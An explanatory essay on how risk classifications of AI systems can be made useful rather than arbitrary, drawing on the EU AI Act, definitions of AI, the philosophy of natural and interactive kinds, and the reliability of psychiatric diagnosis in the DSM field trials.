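# What makes a classification of AI systems useful for risk regulation rather than arbitrary

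## What is being classified, and what does "arbitrary" mean here?

A risk classification of AI is a scheme that sorts AI products into groups and attaches duties to each group. The best-known example in law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. AI companies also have their own schemes. Several publish safety policies that require stronger safeguards before the release of a model that reaches a certain level of ability, for example at helping a novice make a biological weapon. Each group in a scheme is a class, or category. If the classes are ranked, with heavier duties for higher classes, each class is a tier. A trigger is the condition that puts a product in a class.

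Critics often call these schemes arbitrary, which can mean several things, some far more damaging than others. Which meanings matter depends on what the scheme is for and what kind of thing it classifies.

### Why regulators classify

Legislators usually start from an aim that nobody can enforce as it stands, for instance that AI should not endanger people or treat them unfairly. Classification is the step between that aim and duties that an inspector can check. Legislators pick out a group of products by features that an outsider can observe, and then write down what the firms behind those products have to do. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might have to test it for bias, keep the results and warn its customers about known failures.

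Regulators could avoid classes by putting the same duties on every product or by judging each product separately. Uniform duties would either burden an email summariser with the paperwork required of a tool that decides who gets a job interview, or regulate the interview tool as lightly as the summariser. Judging each product separately would be more accurate in principle, but it would take a large expert staff, and a firm would learn its duties only after it had built the product. Classes are less accurate than individual judgments, but cheaper and more predictable. They produce two kinds of error: a class is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within that purpose. Any class of a useful size will have some errors of both kinds, so one misplaced product is not enough to show that a scheme is arbitrary.

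The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. *AI Act*, a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, presents the tiers as a pyramid. Banned practices are at the top. High-risk systems come next, and include AI inside regulated products and AI for listed uses such as recruitment. The third tier is systems that carry only transparency duties, such as some generators of synthetic content, and the base is everything else, which the Act leaves unregulated. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products, fall under a separate chapter that regulates them by capability. The parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added this chapter to the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the general-purpose chapter since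 August 2025. After an amendment in 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The late start of the high-risk rules shows how much work remains after legislators create a tier. Firms are legally presumed to comply if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. They had named the high-risk tier two years earlier, but firms and inspectors still lacked most of the detail they needed to check a product.

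### Defining AI and classifying it

A law's definition of AI determines whether the law covers a piece of software, and its classification of AI systems determines which duties apply. People confuse the two because drafters write both as definitions. A classifying phrase like "high-risk system" can matter more to a firm than the definition of AI.

Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative staff from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, assume that no single definition of AI is the correct one. They trace almost every definition in existing and proposed law to one of four families:

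- A US defence act of 2018 lists five alternative descriptions of AI, which between them cover nearly any software that learns from data or does a task calling for human-like perception or planning.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes an AI system by its capabilities and autonomy.
- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019, disregards the technology and covers automated systems according to their part in important decisions.
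- The AI Act's term "general-purpose AI" covers models with many downstream applications.

After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, drafters began revising the capability-based definitions to cover text and image generators, and the OECD updated its own in 2024. The 2019 bill, which defined scope by effect, needed no update. This is an advantage of that approach, though it can also cover ordinary software.

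Two laws can share a definition of AI but classify systems very differently. The EU AI Act adopts the OECD's definition and adds risk tiers. Congress also drew on the OECD's text for the definition it wrote into US law in 2020, but the act containing it has no tiers.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump gave that US definition a second name. His executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". In the AI industry, superintelligence normally means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses humans in virtually every field, but the order sets no such threshold. Its definition of the new term, quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), refers to the definition of AI already in the statute.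 The statutory text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. This includes spam filters, so the order classifies them as Super Intelligence without changing the legal duties that apply to them.

The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, describes the change as linguistic, leaving existing regulations and contracts as they were. She still expects some trouble, because organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings and perhaps not in others. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence. If Congress passed one that differed from the definition of AI, the term could identify a separate class of systems. Ted Lieu, a Democratic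 congressman from California, already uses it that way. According to Giella, he expects Congress to reserve the term for frontier language models that have reached superintelligence or come close to it. No duties depend on Lieu's distinction yet, but it does separate some AI systems from others, whereas the order applies the new name to everything that counted as AI in August.

### The unit of classification

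Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a large language model that can write, translate, summarise and program. Another firm builds two products on it, one that summarises a user's email and one that ranks job applicants' CVs. A third firm uses the same model for an autonomous coding agent, which takes a task in plain words and then writes, runs and repairs code for hours without supervision, with access to the customer's files and servers. A rival developer trains a model with slightly less computation than the amount at which a law's heavier duties begin, and publishes it for anyone to download and alter.

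A regulator could classify models, systems, uses or developers. Classifying models would not distinguish the email summariser from the CV-ranking tool, because both run on the same model. Only a classification of systems, meaning finished products with their interfaces, permissions and safeguards, would take into account that the coding agent can delete files. Classifying uses would separate ranking applicants from summarising email, even when one recruiter does both in the same chat window. Classifying developers, perhaps by size or safety record, would put duties on a company whatever it releases next. Actual schemes mix these units. The EU's general-purpose rules classify models, but Cavello and colleagues describe the approach behind them as meant to capture particular large AI companies through devices such as thresholds on training computation.

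What a law classifies determines who has to act. If it classifies models, the duties fall on the model's developer, who may not know that a customer is using the model to rank CVs. Classifying uses instead puts the duties on the provider (the firm that develops or markets the ranking tool) or the deployer (the employer that uses it), and neither can retrain the model.

The distinction between model and system therefore matters a great deal, and the law draws it badly. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find out how people define the two. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and many of the model definitions described a model only by its relation to a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters,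 the numbers that training adjusts, and its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers. A system is the model plus further components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. On that definition, a separate filter that blocks harmful requests belongs to the system, and someone who downloads only the model does not get the filter.

Sun and colleagues describe three disputes in which the line between model and system mattered. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the obscene output. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The complaint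 was about the model but the remedy changed the system, and disclosures cannot remove any personal data the model has absorbed. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of facial data. Most US states let the company stay in business, whereas regulators in Canada, Australia and the EU did not. This case is weaker evidence because, as Sun and colleagues concede, differences in privacy law mostly explain that outcome.

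### Four complaints behind one word

Someone who calls a classification arbitrary may mean that nobody gave a reason for it. For example, a regulator might publish a list of high-risk uses that includes ranking job applicants but not ranking prospective tenants, without explaining the difference. The list could still be good, because the complaint is about procedure. If the regulator had reasons for the difference, it can answer the complaint by publishing them.

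It is worse when the reason for a classification does not fit the law's purpose. For example, a law meant to protect applicants from unfair rejection might sort CV-ranking tools by the size of the underlying model, because large models are harder to inspect. But a small, crude model can reject people just as unfairly, so the drafters would have to choose a different criterion, since further explanation would not fix the problem.

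A third complaint is that the scheme treats like cases differently. Two recruiters fill similar jobs and rank their applicants with the same general-purpose model, one through a dedicated tool and the other by pasting CVs into a chatbot. If only the dedicated tool carries duties, the applicants whose CVs went into the chatbot lose protection because of a recruiter's habits. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, make the opposite complaint about the AI Act, that it puts unlike cases in the same class. They object that the Act sorts systems by what they do, when regulators should first settle what kind of entity a system is. On their reading, a companion robot that comforts a grieving child and an algorithm that suggests videos both sit in the limited-risk tier, though they need very different governance. They also write that the Act treats a surgical robot and a deepfake generator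 as comparable. That claim is hard to sustain, because the robot is a regulated medical product and falls under the high-risk rules, while the generator has transparency duties.

Ning and Ding would score each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions (computational, physical, social and cognitive) and then assign it to one of three tiers. Their scheme is open to the same charge, because its lowest tier holds industrial robot arms, recommendation algorithms and diagnostic AI, which have little in common for anyone worried about a missed cancer. They give the social dimension priority because it determines whether duties of care towards attached users apply, a reason that comes from the purpose of the rules rather than from the nature of robots. They also accept that a cleaning robot can become an elderly person's main companion, and so need a new classification, without any change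 to its technical specification. Whether two cases are alike depends on which features are compared, and in regulation the purpose of the law determines which features matter.

Finally, the critic may mean only that the line could have been somewhere else. This is true of every cut-off on a continuous scale. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour could have been 48, because the reasons for having a limit in that region don't single out a number. The complaint has some force close to the line. The downloadable model just under the computation cut-off is hardly safer than one just over it, yet its developer has much lighter duties. That unfairness may be worth accepting if models well below the line differ in risk from models well above it. If they don't, the problem is the scale itself, and moving the cut-off will not help.

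### Four tests

Evidence is most useful for settling the complaints about fit and the treatment of like cases, and these complaints lead to three tests. A fourth test follows from firms' ability to adjust their behavior to the rules.

1. **Prediction.** Does belonging to the class predict the risk that the law is about? For CV-ranking tools, this means finding out whether they wrongly shut out more people, or do so with worse consequences, than software outside the class. A class with this property has validity. Without it, the reason for the class cannot fit the law's purpose, however well the drafters put it.

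2. **Agreement.** Do different assessors put the same product in the same class? If one national authority reads a rule and finds the coding agent high-risk, and another reads the same rule and does not, like cases get unlike treatment even though the rule is fair on paper. The usual name for agreement of this kind is reliability.

3. **Fit of duties.** Would the duties reduce the particular risk, and do they fall on someone who can carry them out? A class may predict harm very well and still come with useless duties. Labelling AI output does nothing about a coding agent that wipes a customer's database. OpenAI's disclosures in Italy had a related defect, since they sat at the wrong level to reach the training data.

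4. **Survival of firms' reactions.** Does the class still work once firms know where its boundary lies? Minerals do not rearrange themselves when a geologist names them. A developer that knows the cut-off can train its next model just below it, and the seller of a CV-ranking tool can start calling it a tool for "organising applications". If a firm reaches a lighter class by removing the dangerous feature, the boundary has done its job. If it gets there by changing the description or the measured value and leaves the risk where it was, that is gaming, and the class gradually stops predicting anything.

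Regulators will often have to trade agreement between assessors against relevance to risk. Assessors would agree almost perfectly when sorting models by number of parameters, because they only have to count, but the count may reveal little about whether a model rejects applicants unfairly. A class for systems that "seriously threaten public safety" is defined by the risk itself, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether a particular coding agent belongs in it.

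## Must regulatory categories be natural kinds?

Critics who call a risk class arbitrary are often comparing it unfavorably with what philosophers call a natural kind, a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only human interests. Chemical elements are an example, since gold differs from lead whatever anybody thinks about either. The EU's class of high-risk AI systems doesn't look like a natural kind, because legislators negotiated its contents and can renegotiate them.

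A critic could turn this contrast into an argument:

1. Regulators have to generalise from cases they know to cases nobody has examined yet.
2. Only natural kinds support generalisations of that sort.
3. Therefore regulatory categories must be natural kinds.

If the argument is sound, most risk tiers now in law are defective, and adding or removing items would not fix them. The claim about regulators is nearly true. The claim about natural kinds fails, though the reason is not obvious and the critic is partly right.

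### Do rules have to generalise?

Suppose an authority tests twenty CV-ranking tools, finds that most of them unfairly reject some groups of applicants, and then requires bias testing for every tool of that type. The authority is assuming that a twenty-first tool will resemble the first twenty. Without that assumption, it would have no grounds for imposing costs on the tool's maker before anyone had examined the tool.

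The philosopher Richard Boyd (1991) argues in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that a definition has to fit the facts to the extent that people use the category for explanation or for induction, meaning inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Biologists use "gene" to predict and explain, so they can't define it however they like. People predict little from calling a piece of cutlery a fish fork, so its definition can be largely arbitrary without harm. Being legally married in New York State falls in between. The legal definition involves consent, which matters a great deal in explaining how people behave, but also rules about which clergy count as properly ordained, which could easily have been different.

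Most risk classes, like marriage, are partly conventional. The date the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply is a convention, and so is the format of the paperwork. But recruitment is on the high-risk list because of a belief about what happens to applicants. So regulators do have to generalise, at least in the part of a class that is supposed to track risk.

### Emeralds, green and grue

A category is projectible if people can expect what they learn about some of its members to hold for the others. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman used an example with a made-up colour word to show how hard it is to say which categories have this property.

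A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we infer that unexamined emeralds are like the examined ones, the same evidence equally supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two generalisations contradict each other, because an emerald first dug up in 2041 would be green under the first and blue under the second.

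Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since the definition of "green" would also mention one if we started from different words. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before 2040 and to green things not examined before then. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, and otherwise bleen".

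Goodman's solution was to compare track records. People have used "green" in countless predictions and "grue" in none, so "green" is better entrenched and they should project it. Boyd appeals instead to background knowledge. He argues that scientists judge a generalisation projectible when it fits theories they already have good reason to accept, and that they revise the judgment when those theories change. For example, trace elements make an emerald green, and the date a miner finds it does not affect them. Boyd's answer seems better for regulators, because new technology has no entrenched vocabulary.

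The puzzle has a regulatory version. Suppose a "screener" is either a CV-ranking tool that someone audits before 2028 or an email summariser that nobody audits before then. If every CV-ranking tool audited so far has been biased, then so has every screener audited so far, and the usual inference from past cases leads the regulator to expect bias in email summarisers that nobody audits before 2028. Nobody would draft that class, but a committee might well define a class by whatever feature the products in last year's incidents shared, such as a chat window. The class would cover all of those incidents but might be no help in predicting new ones. Regulators also need some reason to think that the resemblance will hold in the next case, and the critic is right to ask for one.

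### What holds a kind together

The critic's argument would succeed if only natural kinds could supply such a reason. But philosophers disagree about what a natural kind is, and strict accounts exclude categories that plainly support generalisation.

In *Natural Kinds*, Ian Hacking (2007) traces the idea of a privileged class of kinds to John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843). Mill noticed that white things have almost nothing in common except whiteness and whatever depends on it, whereas chemists keep finding new properties that all samples of phosphorus share and that nobody could have inferred from its definition. He called classes like phosphorus real Kinds and saw an "unfathomable chasm" between them and classes like white things. He also required the shared properties of a real Kind to be independent of each other. Charles Sanders Peirce objected that scientists try to derive every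 property of a substance from a few basic ones, and wherever they succeed, Mill's definition no longer counts the substance as a real Kind.

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the idea that natural kinds have essences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines an essence as a property or set of properties that a thing must have to belong to a kind, and that is sufficient for belonging to it. For gold it would be having 79 protons in the nucleus. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, and he argued that the liquid would not be water. Hacking stresses that the two men meant different things. Kripke put essence at the centre of his theory, whereas Putnam spoke of a hidden structure that members share and kept the word "essence" in quotation marks.

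Essences would help regulators because competent people could agree on what belongs in a category, as assayers agree on whether a ring is gold. But essences are scarce outside physics and chemistry. According to Hacking, the considered opinion among biologists is that no property belongs to all and only the members of a species. Zookeepers can still generalise successfully about tigers. So if "natural kind" means a kind with an essence, categories that are not natural kinds can also support generalisation.

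Boyd holds that many natural kinds, including tigers, are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He calls them homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. Dogs mostly have four legs, two eyes and a particular range of behaviour because they share ancestry, development and surroundings. A dog can lack one of these properties, such as a fourth leg, and still be a dog. Because of the mechanism, people have reason to expect the next dog to resemble the last one.

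Chloé de Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, extends the account to medicine. The mechanism is the bodily disturbance underlying a disease, and it explains why the symptoms, the likely course and the response to treatment go together. Regulators would like categories of this sort, because someone who recognises a case from a few signs also learns what will probably happen and what might help. Whether the capabilities of AI models cluster similarly is an empirical question.

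Natural kinds defined by clusters of properties have vague boundaries. A new species splits off from its parent gradually, so there are always populations in between, and Boyd argues that a definition sharp enough to sort them all would misdescribe evolution. A legislature needs a sharper boundary, because a firm has to know whether the duties apply to it. Even a regulatory class based on a genuine cluster will therefore have a partly conventional boundary.

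### Kinds that the cluster account gets wrong

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's account leaves out kinds that scientists use and includes kinds they reject. Microbial species are among those it leaves out. Microbiologists build a family tree from a genetic marker, then usually treat organisms as one species if their DNA is about 70 per cent similar on a standard test, and check the result against as many observable traits as they can. The 70 per cent threshold is roughly the point at which similarity in DNA and similarity in traits coincide, and it has no basis in theory. Microbiologists want stable groups that are easy to identify, and they define species without reference to mechanisms.

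Genes pose a different problem because biologists define them partly by what they do, and different stretches of DNA can do the same thing. Members of a biological species also differ in regular ways. Only female mammals produce milk, and a caterpillar looks little like the butterfly it becomes. An account based on similarity does not explain these differences well.

Under Boyd's account, two populations with very similar organisms but separate histories would form one species. The main schools of taxonomy count them as two, because they aim to map the branches of the tree of life.

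The microbe example is less damaging than it looks. Ereshefsky and Reydon accept that microbial species take part in causal relations, and the 70 per cent line is useful because it marks where two kinds of similarity meet, which is a modest sort of projectibility. The example does show that people can use a category well without knowing what keeps it together. But they then risk not knowing in advance when it will stop working. This matters more for regulators than for microbiologists, because firms change their products much faster than scientists change their standard tests.

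Ereshefsky and Reydon propose judging the whole practice of classifying instead of the structure of the kind. They distinguish the principles by which scientists sort things from the aims that motivate the sorting, and set three conditions. The sorting must promote the aims, either the sorting principles or the motivating ones must be open to empirical test, and the scheme must not be falling behind its rivals in producing successful classifications. The pheneticists, a school of taxonomists, failed the first condition. They wanted to classify organisms by overall similarity without any theory, but organisms are similar in endless respects, and only a theory could tell them which to count.

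Ereshefsky and Reydon write that if the sorting does not promote the aims, the resulting kinds are "arbitrary with respect to the aims of the classification". This objection applies to sorting CV-ranking tools by model size when the law is meant to protect applicants. Their condition about rival classifications also suits law, because no scheme sorts perfectly and legislators usually have to ask whether another available scheme would sort better.

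John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, is more permissive. His promiscuous realism holds that many cross-cutting classifications can all pick out real divisions, including those used by cooks and in everyday speech. He accepts a folk classification that counts whales as fish. Ereshefsky and Reydon reply that "mammal" belongs to a progressive scheme in current science and "fish" does not, so they favor the scientific category.

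Their reply works if the two classifications are meant to answer the same question, but often they aren't. A rule on the mesh size of nets could sensibly treat a porpoise like a large tuna, since both get stuck. A rule on how long a net may stay under water would have to distinguish them, because the porpoise has to come up for air. Regulators can write both rules without settling what a porpoise really is.

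Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, argues that a category can be a natural kind even if people made its members, so AI products are not ruled out on that ground. Physicists planned the element roentgenium and then made it by fusing bismuth and nickel in an accelerator, and it is as good a chemical element as iron. How much freedom the makers have matters more. Nobody can make a stable nucleus with 120 protons and 10 neutrons. Chemists designing compounds have more freedom, and animal breeders have more still. Khalidi treats these differences as a matter of degree. Software developers probably have more freedom than physicists, chemists or breeders. This gives regulators a practical reason to worry about clusters of software features, because few physical constraints keep the features together.

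### Jade, weeds and poisons

Some everyday categories are useful even though they aren't natural kinds on any strict account. They show how much a regulator can do without natural kinds, and where problems begin.

"Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions and crystal structures. Suppose a dealer measures fifty pieces of jade, all of them jadeite, finds a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre each time, and concludes that all jade is that dense. The conclusion is wrong because nephrite is less dense. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade to make the general point that evidence about one half of such a category tells us little about the other. But both minerals are very tough because their crystals interlock, so a carver's experience with one carries over fairly well to the other. This makes jade projectible (able to support generalizations)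 for carving but not for density.

Weeds share even less, since a weed is any plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. A potato left over from last year's harvest is a weed in this year's wheat. A farmer who knows only that a plant is a weed can expect it to compete with the crop for light and water, which is enough to justify clearing it early, but can't tell which herbicide will kill it. Governments that control weeds by law therefore tend to list particular species.

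"Poison" is the most instructive of the three because whole systems of safety rules depend on it. Carbon monoxide takes the place of oxygen in the blood, cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, and botulinum toxin blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. These substances have no structure in common, and only their effect puts them in one class. Yet the same handling rules work for nearly all poisons, such as labeling the container, locking it away, keeping it apart from food, and not breathing in or touching the contents. These rules work because a poison has to enter the body to harm it, and they block the few routes by which it can. The mechanism that makes the category projectible therefore lies almost entirely in human bodies and habits rather than in the chemicals.

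Categories that are not natural kinds can also support generalisation, unless "natural kind" is defined broadly enough to include poisons, which are grouped by their effect. Regulators can likewise define a class by an effect, and the duties they set will work for new members as long as those duties act on something the members share, such as the way harm reaches people.

This reply to the critic stops working once the duties depend on what differs between members of the category. Doctors treat carbon monoxide poisoning with oxygen and botulism with an antitoxin, so they can't choose a treatment from the word "poison" on a label. A uniform treatment can even do harm. Making the patient vomit was once common advice, but it is dangerous if the patient has swallowed drain cleaner, which burns the throat again on the way up.

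An effect also can't be used to identify a new member of a class until somebody has observed the effect. Poisons are harmful by definition, so saying that they are harmful predicts nothing about an untested powder. Toxicologists have to rely on animal tests or on chemical resemblance to known poisons, so they still depend on chemical kinds. Once they have tested one sample of cyanide, they know that other samples are poisonous too. The class "poison" doesn't need an essence partly because its members have stable natures of their own.

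AI products often lack that second layer. Two copies of the same model with the same settings behave alike, but a product's behavior can change suddenly when its maker updates the model or a customer connects it to new data. A regulator who defines a class as "systems that treat applicants unfairly" has picked the right effect but must still find out which versions of which products have it. The AI Act's drafters avoided this by listing uses, much as governments list weeds, and accepted that some listed systems would be harmless.

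### Categories that change what they classify

Hacking argued that people, unlike minerals, change when others classify them, and he called categories that alter their members "interactive kinds". Khalidi uses the diagnosis of multiple personality to break this process, which Hacking called a looping effect, into steps. Clinicians introduce the concept, classify some patients under it and treat them accordingly. Some of these patients come to identify with the diagnosis, knowingly or not, and acquire new traits. For example, the typical number of alternative personalities per patient rose over the years. Clinicians then revise the concept to match, and the process can begin again.

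Looping can also lead people out of a category, as when some people classified as child abusers reject the label and change their behaviour until it no longer fits them. Either way, what clinicians or officials learned about earlier members may not be true of later ones, which is why Hacking described the subjects of the social sciences as moving targets. If he is right, looping directly threatens projectibility, and such categories need revising as their members change.

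Hacking would probably have said that this does not carry over to products. He granted that whether ponies count as horses matters in law, and to a Shetland pony, but added that this is not because the ponies know the law. Similarly, he wrote of the tuberculosis bacillus, which doctors class as a pathogen and vaccinate against, that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". On this view, a CV-ranking tool is like the pony, because people act on how it is classified but the tool itself does not respond to the classification.

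Khalidi finds this distinction hard to maintain. Even in Hacking's own cases, the effects come from how people treat those they have classified, not from the words alone, and some patients have only a vague sense of what the diagnosis involves. Khalidi's main counterexample is the dog. People thought some wolves were tamer than others and bred from those, perhaps without much planning. This produced a new kind of animal, for which people then needed new categories. He also quotes James Bogen on marijuana. Once the law treats the plants as dangerous drugs, growers change how they cultivate and distribute them. The plants change as a result, although only the growers know the law, and people's ideas about the plants then change too.

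Marijuana seems the closest parallel to AI. A loop needs somebody who knows the category and controls the thing in it, and AI developers fit that description better than any plant breeder. They can also act faster, since a software firm can redesign a product within weeks. Khalidi notes that loops involving awareness tend to run within a lifetime, while breeding takes generations.

Looping is different from removing a hazard or relabelling a product. A seller who makes a CV-ranking tool safe leaves the class for a good reason, like the abuser who stops. If a seller only relabels the tool, what the regulator knew about such tools is still true, so the remedy is inspection rather than a new concept. But if sellers replace the ranking with a written character sketch of each applicant, which recruiters skim and act on, the law has led to a new type of product that may be just as unfair. This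 is looping, and lawmakers have to change the category.

Rico Hauswald (2016), in *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds*, sorts looping effects by whether they affect individuals, categories or kinds. By this distinction, a change of marketing alters neither the individual tool nor the kind of tool it is, and can at most affect how officials apply the category. In practice, marketing changes and product changes are not always separate, since a firm that starts by rewording its brochure may later redesign the product to match. How often firms do each is an empirical question.

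Looping does not always make a class less useful. In *Capricious Kinds*, Jessica Laimann (2020) argues that instability is not what makes interactive kinds troublesome, because some feedback makes them more stable. Regulation could have a similar stabilizing effect. If every provider in a tier follows the same technical standard and hires the same few auditors, their products will grow more alike, and experience with one will be a better guide to the next. But the products might become alike only in their documentation, and inspectors would learn little about harm from that.

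Boyd doubts that the effects of classifying people or things put general knowledge out of reach, because those effects work only through ordinary causes that investigators can study. Governments' definitions of unemployment surely influence how workers and employers behave, but Boyd sees no reason to give up on every generalisation about unemployment and wages. The same seems true of risk classes. These effects give regulators a reason to keep checking a class against new cases, but no reason to think that all classes must fail.

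### Degrees and purposes

The critic's argument still supports a weaker requirement. The members of a regulatory class should resemble each other in the respects that matter to the rule, and there should be some reason to expect that new members will too. Classes can meet this requirement to different degrees, and a class can meet it for one rule but not another. Jade, similarly, meets it for the carver but not for the dealer. Gold meets it for almost every known purpose, which is perhaps its only advantage over "high-risk system" as a class.

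Some recent philosophy supports a similar view. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, questions whether philosophers need a general metaphysics of natural kinds before they can judge how well a science's categories fit the world. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, propose a successor to the cluster account that treats kinds as processes unfolding over time. They hold that both the world and people's practical values shape scientific categories.

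Hacking thinks this sort of development empties the word "natural" of meaning. Philosophers now have many incompatible theories of natural kinds, and one school's paradigm cases are not natural kinds for another. Brian Ellis, a prominent essentialist, excludes biological species, which Boyd treats as the model case. Hacking suspects that each school calls the classifications it most admires "natural" because the word sounds good. He prefers Goodman's term, "relevant kinds", and suggests deleting every mention of natural kinds from any useful discussion of a science to see whether it gets clearer.

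If we replace "natural kinds" with "categories that are projectible for the rule's purpose" in the argument at the start of this section, the premise that only such categories support the generalisations a rule needs becomes true, almost by definition. The conclusion becomes that regulatory categories must be projectible for the rule's purpose, which is correct and gives nobody grounds to complain that the EU's high-risk class is unlike gold. Hacking's objection matters little to the regulator, because the requirement concerns predictions and the reasons for them and does not depend on the term "natural kind".

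A purpose-relative standard has a drawback that essentialists can fairly raise. If two legislators disagree about whether a recruitment law exists to protect applicants or to speed up hiring, no fact about the tools will settle it, and they may end up with different classes that serve their respective purposes equally well. The standard is also open to abuse. Once someone has fixed the purpose, whether a class serves it is a factual matter, and the class can fail. But if a legislature states its purpose as "to regulate the systems on the list", any list would pass. A useful stated purpose has to name a harm that an investigator could also look for, and might find, in products outside the class.

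## What do the revisions of psychiatric diagnosis show about good categories?

For half a century, psychiatrists have faced the problem that AI regulators now face. They sort cases into categories that would fail most tests for natural kinds, and other people use those categories to make decisions, such as what to prescribe or whether insurance will pay. Unlike most regulators, psychiatrists have also measured how well their sorting works.

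Most psychiatric categories come from the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The DSM first appeared in 1952, and its fifth edition, DSM-5, in 2013. The ICD covers all of medicine and supplies the codes that health systems use for records and payment. Their revisers wanted reliability (different clinicians reach the same diagnosis), validity (the diagnosis corresponds to a real difference between patients) and utility (the diagnosis helps somebody decide what to do). Improving one of these usually meant giving up some of another.

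### Validity first, then agreement

Until the 1970s, a psychiatric diagnosis depended heavily on who made it. Psychiatrists in different countries, and sometimes in different hospitals in the same country, used "schizophrenia" for different sorts of patients. If a researcher reported that a drug helped people with schizophrenia, a colleague elsewhere could not be sure that their own patients with that diagnosis had the same illness.

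In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), Eli Robins and Sam Guze proposed a method for validating psychiatric diagnoses. Researchers would describe the illness clinically, look for laboratory findings, write rules that exclude other disorders, follow patients over time, and study their families. Robins and Guze tried the method on schizophrenia. They concluded that patients with a good outlook had a different illness, not a mild form of the same one, because follow-up and family studies separated them from patients with a poor outlook.

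The same department also produced the first modern checklists. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* recounts that a discussion group started meeting there in 1967 at the urging of a trainee, John Feighner. The group set out to write a review of earlier work on diagnosis and ended up drafting new criteria.

DSM-III, published in 1980, extended checklists to the whole manual. A clinician now counted symptoms against a list and checked how long they had lasted. Few of the categories had been through anything like the full programme of Robins and Guze. The definitions left out causes because psychiatrists were bitterly divided about them, and the psychiatrist Awais Aftab (2026), in *The Future DSM*, describes this omission as a way to sidestep the dispute. A psychoanalyst and a biologically minded colleague could give a patient the same diagnosis and still disagree about why the patient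 was ill. To get that agreement, psychiatrists accepted categories that nobody had shown to pick out a single illness.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree. It is misleading when most cases fall in one class, because two people who guess will then agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

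kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in about 18. If they assigned those diagnoses at random, they would both say yes to about 3 patients and no to about 67, and so agree on about 70. They actually agree on 85. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

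The same raw agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when a condition is rarer. If two psychiatrists each diagnose only 10 patients in 100, they will agree on 82 by chance, and agreement on 85 gives a kappa of 0.17. (*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* (2013), an editorial on the trials, gives 0.46 for these figures, which does not match the formula.) Regulators will probably face the same problem, since most AI products are presumably low-risk. Two authorities that each label 2 products in 100 as high-risk will agree on about 96 even if they choose at random.

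### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested some of its diagnoses at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports the results. Researchers grouped incoming patients by their existing diagnosis or symptoms, and sampled rarer groups more heavily to get enough cases. They then randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who did not know any earlier diagnosis. Each clinician interviewed the patient as usual and filled in a computerised checklist. The two interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

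The DSM-5 trials were a harsher test than the DSM-IV trials, which had used carefully selected patients and trained interviewers. The DSM-IV trials also often had two clinicians rate the same videotaped interview, so both heard the same answers. The DSM-5 trials included patients with several disorders at once and patients whose symptoms were unclear.

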